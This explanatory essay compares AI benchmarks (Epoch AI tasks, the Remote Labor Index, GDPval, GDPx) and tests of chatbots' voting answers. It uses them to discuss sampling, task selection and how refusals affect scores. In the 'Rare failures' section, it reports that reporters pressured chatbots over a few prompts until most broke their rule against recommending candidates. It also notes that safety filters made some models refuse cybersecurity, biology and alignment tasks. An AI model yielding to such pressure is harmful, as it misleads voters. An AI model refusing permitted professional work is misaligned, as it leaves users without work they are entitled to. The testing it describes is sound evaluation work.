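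Epoch AI also removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test meant to track progress on unfinished problems, but the remaining tasks are then selected for difficulty and are no longer a sample of ordinary work. If 11 tasks average 65% and a twelfth would score 100%, putting it back raises the average to 68%. More importantly, the finding that "no model met the standard on any task" is partly a result of removing tasks that models can do.

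### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's files at least as good as the professional's.

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety later measured 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of that rise may come from the agent software around the models, which the center also upgraded. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

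GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It completes a far smaller share of a freelancer's projects than a buyer might expect from those scores.

The exams aren't wrong, but one with a one-line answer key doesn't test for malformed files. A grader can quickly check the single answer to a mathematics problem, while an animation has to look right in every frame and arrive in a format the client can open. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the early failures on the index were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

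The gap between 41% and 100% also overstates how far behind the models are. A second freelancer of equal skill doing the same projects would score below 100% too, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's work.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index alongside two similar tests. They expect progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but find the tasks too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that a model could take over a whole job. A freelancer, for example, also has to work out what a vague client wants and notice when the client changes their mind.

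### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a consulting firm, Dewey Square Group, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that about 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. Nobody chose these questions for their difficulty, and the second figure is a simple way to account for harm.

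Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one in three questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%, and the overall 14% is the rate for a voter who picks one of the seven at random, which few people do. If ChatGPT instead received 70% of voters' questions, Claude and Copilot 5% each, and the other four the remaining 20%, about 11% of the answers would be wrong or outdated.

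Anthropic objected that the researchers had asked some questions through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Voters do use the website, but in the comparison described earlier the developer interface scored 3.4 points higher, and a gap that size is far too small to explain a rate of one in three. However, the researchers who measured that gap turned web search off where they could, and up-to-date election answers depend heavily on search. The nonprofit could settle the matter by publishing its comparison.

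Other testers got different rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers as failures would raise the failure rate even if the chatbots were no worse. The language of the questions can also matter, and a sample of questions in English can't represent voters who ask in Spanish. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examines language gaps in answers about elections.

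### Rare failures

NPR also ran its own test to look for failures. Its reporters posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five declined at first. The reporters then pressed them, for example by saying they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave a list of candidates to at least some of the voters.

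OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response "is not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Anthropic said that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations in one week of September. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, disagreed, saying that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time".

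The companies are right that NPR's test can't show how often voters get such lists. If Anthropic's figure is typical, at most 1 conversation in 10,000 could lead to one. But that is still up to 100 in every million conversations, and the share probably rises as an election approaches. Ahmed is also right that a single list shows the rule can fail.

A random sample would probably have missed the problem. If 1 question in 10,000 leads to a certain failure, a sample of 1,000 questions will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching one, a tester needs about 30,000 questions, which is more than experts can mark. People who hunt for failures, or who keep the questions that models get wrong, can find one in an afternoon. When a failure could lead to a fatal dose or a collapsed floor, finding it matters more than estimating the everyday error rate precisely.

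Everyday questions also separate strong models poorly. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that the difference shows up on difficult, complex or long tasks. Developers therefore need those tasks to measure progress, but a buyer who has only everyday questions can take the cheaper model.

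The two kinds of test work well in sequence. Once a tester has hunted down a type of failure, they can search the logs for questions of that type, have someone check a sample of the matches, and estimate how common such questions are, which gives the missing share *s*. The search will miss some questions that users phrased in unexpected ways, so it's also worth checking a random sample of the rest.

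### Whose work counts

A sample of tasks represents only the kinds of work its makers chose to include. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The slides for *GDPval* give a total of 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public. Experts compare pieces of work and explain in writing which they prefer and why.

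The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks GDPval is wrong to draw its tasks from across the economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can make good use of the strongest models, rather than from the economy as a whole. Their rival test, GDPx, covers 11 such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and AI research, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. They also consider GDPval's tasks too old to test today's agents.

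An economist who wants to know how AI might affect American office work should prefer GDPval, while an investor trying to guess which company will sell the most expensive model has good reason to look at GDPx. Neither test measures whether a chatbot knows the voter registration deadline, because both cover only paid work.

SemiAnalysis also wants its tasks to be both typical and extremely hard. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call the 206 tasks "truly representative of their respective domains". Yet the launch article discusses making tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, and the top score at launch was 12%. In law and finance, almost every model scored zero. Lawyers already find these models somewhat useful, so the legal tasks can't be a fair sample of lawyers' ordinary work. GDPx is better understood as a selection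 of hard tasks from valuable fields.

SemiAnalysis's results also depend on how it treats refusals. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the firm also publishes a second ranking that leaves out those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. It says either ranking could be correct. For a security company, a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence of how capable the model is.

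On the main ranking in late November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch AI's staff tasks. With 206 tasks, the standard error of that gap is probably close to 3 points, so the two models are roughly tied on GDPx. A company choosing between them would learn more by giving both models 100 jobs from its own files and having the people who normally check such work grade the results.
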